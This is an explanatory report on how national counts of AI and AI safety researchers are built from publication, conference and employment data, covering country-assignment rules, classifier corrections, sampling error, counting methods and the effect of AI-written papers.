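# Measuring national AI research and safety talent with publication and migration data

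## What a national count of AI researchers measures

A national count of AI researchers is an estimate of how many people in a country do research on artificial intelligence. Governments use these counts to plan university places, visas and research budgets, and to compare themselves with rivals. Scholars use them to study how scientists move between countries, and a smaller group of users wants to know how many of the researchers work on making AI systems safe. Official statistics rarely separate AI from the rest of computing, so analysts mostly build their counts from research papers, which name their authors and the institutions that employ them.

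Counts of a country's AI researchers can differ widely depending on whom they include. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives a figure of 30,000 active AI researchers in China, based on Digital Science's publications database. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, Digital Science finds more active AI researchers in China than in the US, Britain and Europe combined. If both statements rest on the same count, the US has fewer than 30,000. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of AI authors and inventors in the US at 220,520 for 2025, more than seven times the ceiling that Digital Science's comparison implies. Both figures could be correct. Stanford's comes from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by their research, their data deposits and the models they release, and this is evidently a much wider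 group than Digital Science's "active researchers". Stanford's data also exclude China, so dividing its US figure by Digital Science's China figure would not give a meaningful comparison of the two countries.

### One researcher, four countries

Lin, a hypothetical researcher, holds a Malaysian passport. She took her first degree in Beijing, finished a doctorate in Pittsburgh in 2021, and has worked in London for an American technology firm since 2022. A national count could assign her to Malaysia, China, the United States or the United Kingdom, depending on whether it goes by citizenship, education, employer or place of work.

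| Rule | Country |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Malaysia |
| First degree (origin country) | China |
| Graduate degree (training country) | United States |
| Where she works now (work country) | Britain |
| Where her employer has its headquarters | United States |

Every row is a sensible way to count researchers, but confusion arises when an analyst switches rows without telling the reader, or when a reader mistakes one row for another. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), a widely used study of authors at a leading AI conference, counts in two ways. Its chart of researchers at US institutions uses the location of the institution's headquarters, so Lin would appear as American talent. Its chart of where researchers from China now live uses the person's own location, so she would appear in Britain.

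Lin would also be counted as Chinese in that second chart, because the study treats the country of the first degree as the country of origin. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which updated the same dataset, calls the first degree a rough proxy for origin. It gives the wrong origin for Lin, but most people take their first degree in their home country, and CVs list degrees but seldom passports.

Statisticians have long faced this problem in counting scientific workers. The OECD's *Canberra Manual* (1995), a guide to such counts, says that each person must be assigned to a country by a single attribute. It considers residence, workplace, nationality and the location of the company, finds none of them ideal, and chooses residence. It rejects workplace because some qualified people have no job, and nationality because it assigns many people to countries where they neither live nor work.

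Under the national-accounts rules that the manual follows, foreign students remain residents of their home country. Lin therefore belonged to Malaysia's stock of scientific workers during her doctorate, and would have joined America's only if she had stayed on afterward. MacroPolo instead counts graduate students where they study, and estimated that removing all international students would shrink the US pool of top AI researchers by nearly 20%.

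### From a person to a country

Five kinds of data do most of the work.

- Conference proceedings are the collected papers of a meeting such as NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences.
- Open bibliographic databases catalogue papers from every field; OpenAlex, a free one, held 271.3 million works in November 2025, by the account of Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*.
- Researcher registries, above all ORCID, give each person a permanent identifier and let people enter their own employment history.
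- Surveys of doctorate holders ask people directly where they trained and what they do now.
- Professional-network profiles, such as LinkedIn pages, are CVs that people write for themselves, and they cover some who never publish.

Analysts often check one kind of data against another. For instance, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) inferred migration from the addresses on papers, then tested the result against the ORCID histories of 63,697 graduates.

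A count based on papers uses affiliations to assign researchers to countries. When Lin writes a paper, a database lists her as its author and records her affiliation (the institution she names on the paper), which the count then matches to a country.

The count can fail at the first step because Lin may not publish. Her firm may keep its best work private. The *Merged Academic Corpus*, which the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses for its research tools, has over 280 million articles but contains only public research. If Lin publishes nothing in her first two years in London, her latest paper will still list a Pittsburgh address, and a count based on papers will place her in the US until 2024.

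The next step is to match papers to authors. ETO's underlying sources list no author for 21% of its articles. For the rest, software has to group the papers by person. Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for Claudia Goldin, the 2023 Nobel laureate in economics, and found her work split across three profiles, so a simple headcount would include her three times. The opposite error, combining two people with the same name in one profile, makes a country's count too low and is more likely with short romanised names.

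Affiliation data can be missing or wrong. Borrego and Urbano cite an estimate that more than 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of their institutional information. The gaps are worst among older papers and in the social sciences and humanities, so recent AI papers should have fewer. Wrong affiliations are harder to spot. In one record, the software had combined the author's real employer with organisations from the funding note and a South Korean drug company. Borrego's own profile wrongly lists eight past institutions, and Urbano's lists eleven. Even correct affiliations depend on the source the analyst uses. For NeurIPS 2025, the website AI World used what authors had entered when they registered on OpenReview, a platform for conference submissions. For the ICLR 2026 conference, it switched to a more direct source.

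According to *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), OpenAlex assigns the country last, by matching the affiliation text to an entry in ROR, an open register of research organisations, and copying the country from that entry. If it finds no match, it sends the text to a geocoding service, which estimates a location from the words. Lin's assigned country depends a lot on what she typed. If her affiliation line has only the firm's name, OpenAlex may well match it to the American parent.

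These gaps affect some countries more than others. Among the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex that *Beyond openness* (2025) examined, 1,046,425 (68%) had affiliation text but only 682,471 (44%) had a linked institution. An analyst who relies on the linked field therefore misses about 364,000 articles with affiliation text, most of them presumably from Chinese institutions. AI researchers in China publish heavily in English-language conferences, so the error should be smaller in a count of AI researchers than in a count of all scientists, but it would still undercount China.

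### Stock, flow and capacity

Eurostat's *Human resources in science and technology (HRST) stock* (2021), a glossary entry from the EU's statistics office, defines a stock as the number of people who meet a set of criteria at one point in time. The companion entry, *Human resources in science and technology (HRST) flow* (2021), defines a flow as the number who start or stop meeting the criteria during a period. Migration is only part of this flow. A country's stock at the end of a year equals its stock at the start, plus arrivals from abroad, new graduates and other entrants to the field, minus people who leave the country, retire or change field.

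The stock of researchers and the net flow can move in opposite directions, or differ so much in scale that one hides changes in the other. Stanford HAI reports that US net flow, arrivals minus departures, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Those are twelve-month rolling averages. If they average monthly numbers, as they appear to, the 2025 figure comes to roughly 312 people a year, or 0.14% of the stock of 220,520, compared with about 1.8% at the 2022 rate. A 92% fall in net arrivals therefore barely changes the stock, and a reader who watched only the stock would miss it for years. Net flow can also hide turnover, since a net gain of 26 could mean 30 arrivals and 4 departures or 1,030 arrivals and 1,004 departures. Finding out who moved requires tracking individuals, as the Hoover Institution did when it traced the institutional histories of researchers at the Chinese AI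 company DeepSeek.

Stocks and flows count people, not research. A country's output is the papers its researchers have published, and its capacity is the research its people could do. The Government of Canada (1981) drew a similar distinction. It called a count by education a "capacity" measure, because it indicates what the people living in a country are able to do, and a count by occupation a measure of use, and it thought neither was adequate alone. Suppose a country has 400 people with doctorates in machine learning, of whom 12 have published on AI safety. Its safety output comes from those 12 people. Its capacity might be several times greater, or hardly greater at all if the other 388 would never leave their jobs, and it is impossible to tell which from papers alone.

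A count of researchers can measure the number of people or the time they spend on research. If Lin spends one day a week on safety research and four on advertising models, she adds one to a headcount of safety researchers but only 0.2 to a count of full-time equivalents (FTE). UNESCO's *Indicator 9.5.2* defines FTE as the hours actually spent on research divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. The OECD recommends headcounts for measuring stocks of people and considers FTE preferable for measuring research effort.

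### Precision, recall and the corrected count

Analysts seldom read every paper. They run a classifier, a program that sorts papers by topic, and count the papers it flags. Precision and recall measure how well the classifier does this. For example, a classifier might flag four papers from a set of ten when five of the ten are about AI safety, and three of the four it flags might be among those five. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are about safety, 3 out of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of safety papers that the classifier flagged, 3 out of 5, or 60%.

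These two numbers are enough to recover the true total. The correctly flagged papers equal the observed count times precision (4 × 0.75 = 3). They also equal the true count times recall (5 × 0.6 = 3). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by recall gives

$$\text{true count} = \text{observed count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

and here 4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 5. ETO's classifier for AI safety articles has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so 1,000 flagged articles would imply about 916 real ones. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. It repairs the total only: some 269 of the 1,000 flagged articles are still wrong, and nobody knows which. The same arithmetic works for affiliations. Borrego and Urbano report a check on the French engineering school École des Ponts, in which OpenAlex retrieved 93% of the school's output while 24%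 of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions. A raw count of 1,000 papers for the school should come down to about 817.

All this holds only if someone measured precision and recall on material like that being counted. Precision is more sensitive to the material than recall, because it depends on how common the true items are in the pool. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) showed this in *Prevalence Determines Precision* by running a program that detects economic announcements from jumps in stock-index futures prices on three sets of candidate dates. Where every date was a real announcement, the program made no false detections; where 82% were real, 9.0% of its detections were false; and where only about 10% were real, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision from the first two sets predicts 0.955 for the third, but the measured value was 0.183.

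Suppose a classifier catches 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Its makers test it on 1,000 workshop papers, 200 of them about safety. It flags 160 correctly and 16 wrongly, a precision of 91%. An analyst then runs it on 10,000 general AI papers, 100 of them about safety, and it flags 80 correctly and 198 wrongly. Multiplying the 278 flagged papers by the workshop precision and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 316 safety papers, more than three times the true number. Using the precision on the general papers, 29%, gives 100. The same error can affect a comparison of two countries if safety makes up a larger share of AI research in one of them. ETO's figures call for some caution because the articles its staff labelled by hand came partly from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common. The precision is probably lower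 across AI research as a whole.

One way round the problem is to leave precision out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that uses recall and specificity, the share of irrelevant items that the classifier rightly leaves alone:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

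In the example, this gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.98 − 1), or 1%, which is correct. But if the test had put specificity at 97% instead of 98%, the formula would have given a negative number of papers. Recall measured on one pool also doesn't always hold for another. Counts from Huang and colleagues imply that their program caught 90% of real events in the easiest set and about 66% in the hardest.

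It is safest to measure precision and recall on the pool itself, though recall takes more work. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the standard method, which is to draw random samples from the flagged and the unflagged documents and judge them by hand. In the example, the unflagged pile holds 9,722 papers, including 20 missed ones, so someone who read 500 of them at random would expect to find about one.

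### Before the counting starts

An estimate needs an answer to four questions before anyone downloads a file.

A national count of AI researchers depends on who qualifies as one. It may require one AI paper ever, one in the past three years, or only a relevant job title, with no paper at all. It also depends on whether doctoral students are included.

Where? By residence, workplace, headquarters, passport or degree, with the same rule in every table.

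A count of the researchers in a country (a stock) needs a date, and a count of those entering or leaving (a flow) needs a period. The date should not be too recent, because databases take time to add new papers. ETO warns that its latest years are incomplete, and a country's count can seem to fall only because its newest papers are missing.

The analyst also has to decide what work counts as AI research. For a safety count, the analyst must then decide whether safety includes fairness and robustness or only the control of advanced systems, and whether someone who works on it one day a week is a safety researcher.

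A usable count of Britain's AI researchers is a headcount of people, including doctoral students, who were living in Britain on 31 December 2025 and had published at least one AI paper in the previous three years. This includes Lin if she has published such a paper. Counting people who work for a British institution, rather than people who live in Britain, would exclude her.

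## Choosing the population and the data source

No register lists every AI researcher in Britain or any other country, so an analyst has to start from a group that somebody has already recorded. Most published estimates use the authors at one selective conference, everyone in a bibliographic database, or the people in a set of employment records. This choice determines much of the result. China leads the US by 37% to 32% in a sample of authors at a 2025 conference, while the Zeki data behind Stanford's US figure exclude China.

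### Authors at one conference

Later conference studies mostly copy the Global AI Talent Tracker, which Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee produced in 2020 at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes its design. The team sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and looked up where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school, and was working at the time. MacroPolo repeated the study for the 2022 conference and later closed.

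The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) covers the 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, about six times as many people as in the 2019 sample. The newspaper's staff traced the authors' education with a mixture of AI and manual search. The larger sample reduces sampling error, but not the error from matching names to the wrong CVs.

Studies sample researchers because finding their degrees takes a lot of work. A program can collect authors' affiliations for a whole conference. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) did this for every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025, so its count has no sampling error. But papers don't list authors' first degrees, so a study of where researchers come from has to find a CV for each author.

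A sample of papers also favours prolific people, because someone with six papers at the conference has six chances to enter the sample. Unless the analyst corrects for this, the shares describe places on author lists rather than people, and a country whose researchers each write many papers will seem to have more researchers than it does.

### Does acceptance pick out the top fifth?

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because the conference accepted 21.6% of papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, but a paper acceptance rate doesn't show where authors rank among all AI researchers.

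An acceptance rate is the share of submitted papers that are accepted. Most researchers submit with coauthors, and many submit more than one paper. If each paper had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, someone with two submissions would have a 44% chance of at least one acceptance, and someone with five would have a 76% chance. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers can therefore accept work from well over a quarter of the people who submitted.

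The more serious problem is that the rate covers only those who chose to submit. Calling a group the top fifth requires a count of the whole population. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the 2025 conference accepted 5,290 papers in its main track. At The Economist's average of 6.7 authors per paper, that makes about 35,000 places on author lists, some 13,000 of them in Chinese organisations and 22,000 elsewhere. The 13,000 are at most 43% of Digital Science's 30,000 active researchers in China. The broadest count outside China is Zeki's, which covers around 800,000 people in 115 countries, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). The 22,000 are at most 3% of that count. Depending on the population, the conference's authors could therefore be the top two-fifths or the top thirtieth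 rather than the top fifth.

The "top 20%" label also hides how much the conference has grown. NeurIPS accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, at nearly the same acceptance rate. Unless the number of outstanding researchers also rose almost fourfold, the 2025 group is less selective than the 2019 group, though the label would fit both equally well. It's safer to call these people NeurIPS authors and let readers judge how good they are.

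### How much a sample can settle

A sample gives an estimate of a share, and a confidence interval shows how far the estimate could be from the truth by luck alone. A 95% interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* independent people, the usual approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an earlier study of NeurIPS 2018, included in its sample 14 authors who were born in China, went to graduate school in the US and had since moved to a different employer. Of these, 11 (79%) worked at US institutions. The formula gives a margin of 21.5 points, which matches the 22 points that MacroPolo published. It also puts the top of the interval slightly above 100%, because the approximation is unreliable for samples this small. The Wilson interval,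 which is designed for small samples, runs from 52% to 92%.

In the same study, the reported margin of error does not apply to the finding most readers would take away, that 59% of the China-born authors worked at US institutions. MacroPolo sampled 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and reported a margin of 7.8 points. The formula gives about that figure for a share near 88%, which is roughly the proportion of the surname group that MacroPolo judged to be China-born. The 59% figure is based on only about 60 people, so its margin is about 12 points.

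Margins of error also widen for subgroups in the tracker. If the authors are independent, a share of all 675 has a margin of less than 4 percentage points. Only about 180 of them came from China, so estimates of where those researchers went have a margin of about 7 points.

For The Economist's finding, what matters is the gap between China and the US. Both shares come from one sample, and an author who counts toward one cannot count toward the other, so the interval for the gap needs its own formula:

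$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

Putting 0.37, 0.32 and 4,000 into the formula gives China a clear lead of 5 points, plus or minus 2.6. But the formula assumes 4,000 independent draws, and The Economist drew 600 papers. Co-authors tend to work together, often in one building. If each paper's authors all worked in the same country, the names after the first would add no information, and the sample would be equivalent to only 600 draws. China's lead would then be 5 points, plus or minus 6.6, which is compatible with a small American lead.

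The truth lies somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians deal with this kind of clustering by working out an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of authors per paper (6.7), and *ρ* measures how well one author's country predicts a co-author's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| *ρ* | Independent draws | China's share | China's lead over the US |
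|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 37% ± 1.5 | 2.4 to 7.6 points |
| 0.29 | 1,500 | 37% ± 2.4 | 0.8 to 9.2 points |
| 0.49 | 1,060 | 37% ± 2.9 | 0 to 10 points |
| 1 | 600 | 37% ± 3.9 | −1.6 to 11.6 points |

So the lead is clear only if *ρ* is below about 0.49. Two authors picked from different papers will work in the same country about 25% of the time, since 37% are in China, 32% are in the US and the rest are spread thinly. At a *ρ* of 0.49, co-authors share a country about 62% of the time. Many papers come from a single laboratory, so the real figure could easily be higher. The 600 papers are about a ninth of those accepted. If the aim is only to describe that one conference, this narrows the intervals by some 6% and raises the threshold from 62% to 68%. But papers with very long author lists weigh more than short ones, so the sample gives somewhat less information than the formula suggests.

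An analyst who has the data can avoid guessing *ρ* by drawing 600 papers from the sample at random with replacement, recalculating the lead, repeating this a few thousand times and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole papers accounts for the clustering. The lead also has separate support, since The Economist found more lead authors in China than in the US in a tally that appears to cover the whole conference.

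### Who stays away from the conference

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It would be no wider if half of a country's best researchers never submitted to NeurIPS, and some groups do not submit there.

The largest missing group is probably the staff of closed laboratories. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work for companies that keep their research secret, while China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its researchers to publish. This bias lowers the American share. China's lead of 5 points amounts to about 1,800 of the 35,000 places on author lists. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. Four groups of that size would cancel the lead if all their members were researchers of NeurIPS standard and none of them published there. China has unpublished researchers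 too, so this calculation gives only the scale of the problem.

Promotion rules also favour China in counts of conference papers. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers from top conferences to advance, so a Chinese researcher may be more likely to submit than an equally good American one. This incentive can also change suddenly, as it did in 2026.

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation released a handbook for its 2026 conference. The foundation wrote that it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to people representing organisations under US sanctions (Caixin, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). The handbook linked to a US government database that, according to The Wire China (2026), lists dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts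 top AI conference after ban on papers* adds Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to those affected. Within days the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott, withdrew its funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". It also said that papers at NeurIPS 2026 would not count as achievements for its projects, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash*, a weaker source than the others.

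NeurIPS (2026) then apologised and corrected the policy. It explained that the link covered much wider restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It welcomed submissions from all institutions that comply with the corrected policy.

The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and anyone who repeats the tracker on its authors will have to allow for this dispute. If the field stayed exactly as it was in 2025 but one in five China-based authors sent their work elsewhere, China's share would fall from 37% to 32% and the American share would rise from 32% to 35%. The United States would overtake China even though nobody had moved. A boycott by about one in seven would be enough to bring the two countries level. Researchers also change conferences for more ordinary reasons, such as travel costs or a new favourite venue for their subfield.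 Counting several conferences together removes most of this effect, as long as the analyst counts each person once.

### Everyone in a database

A bibliographic database avoids the quirks of a single conference, but someone has to decide which of its papers are about AI, and the resulting counts differ widely. Ellis reports that Digital Science counted 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, up from just under 10,000 in 2000. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) describes a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and a research arm of the publisher Springer Nature, which put China's output alone at 273,900 that year, or 29% of the world total. This implies about 944,000 papers worldwide, nearly sixteen times Digital Science's count.

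Differences in coverage could hardly produce a gap that wide, so most of it must come from the definition. A narrow definition includes only papers that develop AI methods, while a broad one also includes papers that use them, such as a hospital study that applies a standard image classifier. Our World in Data (2025), which draws on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, counts both kinds. A headcount built on the broad definition will include many doctors and engineers who wouldn't consider themselves AI researchers.

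The Georgetown data cover publications in English and Chinese, including theses and books. An English-only database would undercount China's researchers by missing those who write for domestic journals. NeurIPS, whose papers are in English, has the same limitation to a lesser degree.

Students are another source of disagreement, and excluding them can reverse which side has more researchers. The Economist, citing Digital Science, puts the share of students at 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% in the West. Ellis mentions only a "massive student and postdoctoral population". If the 47% applies to the 30,000 active researchers in China, about 15,900 of them are not students. The combined total for the US, Britain and Europe is below 30,000. If it is 25,000, about 17,500 of them are not students, and the West is ahead once both sides exclude students. The same is true for any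 Western total above about 22,700.

Whether to include students depends on the purpose of the estimate. A ministry looking for people who could lead a laboratory next year should leave most of them out. A ministry planning for 2035 would want to include them, because many will be senior researchers in that decade, though not necessarily in the country where they are studying. Counting students separately from other researchers serves both purposes.

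### People in employment records

Employment records include people who never publish, so they are a natural choice for studying closed laboratories. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, combines public professional profiles with job postings. Its dataset covered 616 million people in September 2025, according to interface, a European technology policy institute that used it to study AI skills for the environment. Employment records can also track people over short intervals. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) maps the movement of AI talent between April 2024 and September 2025, when many researchers would have published only one or two papers.

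The drawback is a loose definition of who counts. Someone with "machine learning" in their job title may be a researcher, a programmer who maintains a recommendation system, or a salesperson. The dataset also covers only people who keep a public profile on the networks the company collects from, and coverage is probably thinnest in China.

Zeki's data leave out China entirely. The firm draws on 30,000 open sources to trace each person's career, influence and skills, and Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) calls the people it covers the top 800,000 in AI. The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders cannot test how the firm chooses them. The summary of Stanford's 2026 report, quoted in Fortune (2026), calls the US home to the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". If this claim rests on Zeki's data, as Stanford's headcount for the US does,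 it leaves China out of the comparison and would mislead a reader who had not seen Digital Science's count.

Comparing several sources helps most when they have opposite biases. Conference counts tend to understate the US because closed laboratories publish less of their work. Employment records tend to understate China, so a Chinese lead in those records would be strong evidence that China is ahead. If each source instead shows a lead for the country it covers best, the differences mostly reflect coverage.

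### Papers that people did not write

Every count of researchers that starts from papers relies on the assumption that a paper takes somebody months of work, so more papers mean more researchers. Language models have made this assumption less reliable, because one person can now produce far more manuscripts than before.

NeurIPS (2026) has some of the best evidence on AI-written papers. The chairs of its position-paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view, allowed authors to use AI only for light editing. They ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it classes as AI-written. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs rejected 178 submissions without review and asked for proof that people had written another 123. In the datasets and evaluations track, the share of papers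 scoring 90% or more rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026.

The share of papers flagged as AI-written depends on the detector's settings. When the chairs shortened the stretches of text to about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The stricter test also missed three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the purpose, scoring only seven above 90%, a recall of 70%. If everything it flagged really was AI-written, dividing 12.7% by 0.7 gives a corrected share of 18%. But ten papers is a tiny sample, and the Wilson interval for the recall runs from 40% to 89%, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 32%. Even 14% is high for a track that forbade AI-written papers.

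Conference reviewers reject most submissions, and Pangram classed only 1% of the papers that ICLR accepted for 2026 as AI-generated. AI-generated papers should therefore distort a sample of researchers with accepted conference papers much less than a database that includes preprints, which don't have to pass peer review.

In such a database, AI-written papers distort a national count in two ways. They raise the number of papers per researcher, so any estimate that converts papers into people, for example by assuming two papers per person per year, will overcount researchers. They also make it easier to meet a low threshold, such as one paper on AI in three years, which someone who does little research can now meet with an afternoon's work. The NeurIPS chairs treated several single-author papers from one person as grounds for closer scrutiny, and an analyst can do the same. A sudden rise in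 papers per author in one country is worth checking before reporting it as growth in the workforce.

### Checking where a figure comes from

A website that calls itself the MacroPolo Archive hosts a page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and marked "Version 3.0". The page is a fake, or at least an untrustworthy successor to the original tracker. It gives the share of top China-educated researchers who still work in China as 11%, down from 16% in 2019. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that China is failing to keep its researchers and that the problem is getting worse.

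The quickest check is to compare figures for the baseline year, 2019, because any revision needs an explanation and the original data are still in use. Sheehan, who helped build the tracker, reanalysed those data with Zhuang and put the share of China-educated authors at Chinese institutions in 2019 at 37%. MacroPolo's figure, published in 2020 and based on where people physically were, was 34%. The margin of about 7 points for this subgroup is large enough to cover that difference, but not a figure of 16%.

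The trend does not hold either. MacroPolo noted in its 2023 update that more Chinese researchers were working in China, and The Economist found that the share doing so was still rising in 2025.

A reader could catch the problem from the site alone, without having heard of Sheehan. The tracker page lists 9,087 accepted papers from three conferences and describes its method as identifying all their authors, yet it counts only 4,622 people. That is about one author for every two papers, whereas The Economist found almost seven authors per paper. Elsewhere the same page attributes all 4,622 people to a single conference, and the site's *Methodology* page also names only NeurIPS. The tracker page puts the share of top researchers educated in China at 38%, but the site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts it at 47%, which is MacroPolo's actual figure for 2022. No page names an author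 to contact about these discrepancies.

The site may be an honest attempt to continue a closed project, or somebody may have generated its text to attract visitors, but its figures are unusable either way. MacroPolo's own site still carries the 2020 and 2023 editions, and anybody quoting the tracker should quote those.

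## Assigning papers and authors to countries

Most AI papers have several authors, often in different countries, so an analyst with a sound list of papers still has to decide how much of each paper belongs to each country. Take a paper with four authors. Two work in the United States, one works in China, and the fourth lists both a Chinese university and a British one. The first name on the paper belongs to one of the two in the United States. The three usual rules share out the credit like this:

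| Rule | US | China | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1 |
| First-author counting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Full counting gives one credit to every country with at least one author. Fractional counting divides one credit equally among the authors. Suppose a paper has four authors, with the first in the United States, another in China, and the fourth affiliated with institutions in both China and the UK. Each author gets a quarter, and the fourth author's quarter is split equally between the two countries, so China gets 0.25 + 0.125 and the UK gets 0.125. First-author counting gives all the credit to the United States, but would have given it to China if the author in China had been listed first.

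*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) distinguishes versions of fractional counting that divide a paper equally among its authors, addresses, organisations or countries. Dividing the example by country gives each country a third. Dividing it by organisation gives the US and China 0.4 each if all five institutions are different, so the US no longer leads. The table divides by author, which is the best version for a study of researchers because it assigns credit to individual people.

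### What each rule rewards

Full counting shows how many papers a country took part in. It favours countries whose researchers often co-author with researchers abroad, since the UK gets as much credit for an eighth of the example paper as the US gets for half. The credits also add up to more than the number of papers. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) found 780 country-paper pairs among 504 papers, or 1.55 credits per paper. In *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026), the top ten countries' shares of the papers based on language models add up to 140%.

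Fractional counting estimates contribution, and its credits add up to the number of papers, so a country's share is its share of all the papers counted. Most studies that compare it with full counting prefer it, according to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), and it is the better default for comparing countries. But it assumes that everyone on a paper did the same amount of work, and it favours countries whose researchers write mainly with one another.

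First-author counting credits each paper to the country of its first author, who in machine learning has usually done most of the work, often as a doctoral student. The method therefore favours countries with many doctoral students and gives no credit to the supervisor's country when that is different. Many papers have several joint first authors, and in those cases only the one listed first counts.

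The method of crediting papers with several institutions can change which country appears to lead. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a chart of the ICLR 2026 conference by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, who analysed more than 5,000 accepted papers. The chart gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on. Among the top 50 institutions, mainland China had about 44% of the total and the US about 32%. When Lopushanskyy split the credit for each paper among its institutions, the US had 28.3% and mainland China 28.1%.

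Part of the Chinese lead came from adding up institutions. A paper by authors at Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Alibaba counts three times for China under the chart's rule, but would count once under full counting by country. The two sets of figures also seem to have different denominators, because the two countries' combined share drops from 76% to about 56%. Some of the remaining 44% may belong to either country. Sallan notes that many addresses in Lopushanskyy's data name only something like a department of computer science, and end up under "Other". The two countries are 0.2 points apart, so the unplaced papers could put either one ahead.

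### Papers or people

Two countries can swap places in a ranking when it counts authors instead of papers. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI systems for *Whose fairness?* and counted both papers and authors.

| Country | Papers with any author there | Authors | Papers with first author there |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 389 | 1,145 | 337 |
| UK | 79 | 183 | 47 |
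| China | 60 | 241 | 51 |
| Germany | 60 | 148 | 39 |
| Italy | 27 | 52 | 18 |
| India | 25 | 64 | 20 |

The UK has more papers than China (79 to 60) but fewer authors (183 to 241). China has four authors per paper and the UK has 2.3, so the same number of papers implies many more people in China. Researchers in China were first authors on 85% of the papers they took part in, against 59% for researchers in the UK, who more often joined projects led elsewhere. Italy and India also swap places between the paper and author counts.

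The authors column is the one to use for a national headcount, but it is also the most open to error. Shrestha and colleagues identified people by name alone, so two researchers called Wei Zhang count as one. This probably makes China's author count too low and understates its lead. The paper counts are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the same study lists 70 UK papers instead of 79, though the UK would still be ahead of China. China leads by only four first-authored papers, so different search terms could reverse the order.

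For NeurIPS 2025, The Economist published first-author totals for every country alongside its 600-paper sample. China has 2,152 and the US 1,810, followed by South Korea (244), Britain (230) and Germany (210). The country totals add up to 5,763, more than the 5,290 papers in the main track, so they evidently include the smaller tracks. The totals cover the whole conference, so unlike the 600-paper sample they have no sampling error. China's lead is 342 papers, or 5.9 percentage points. Each paper is counted separately, so someone who is first author on three papers is counted three times.

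### From an address line to a country

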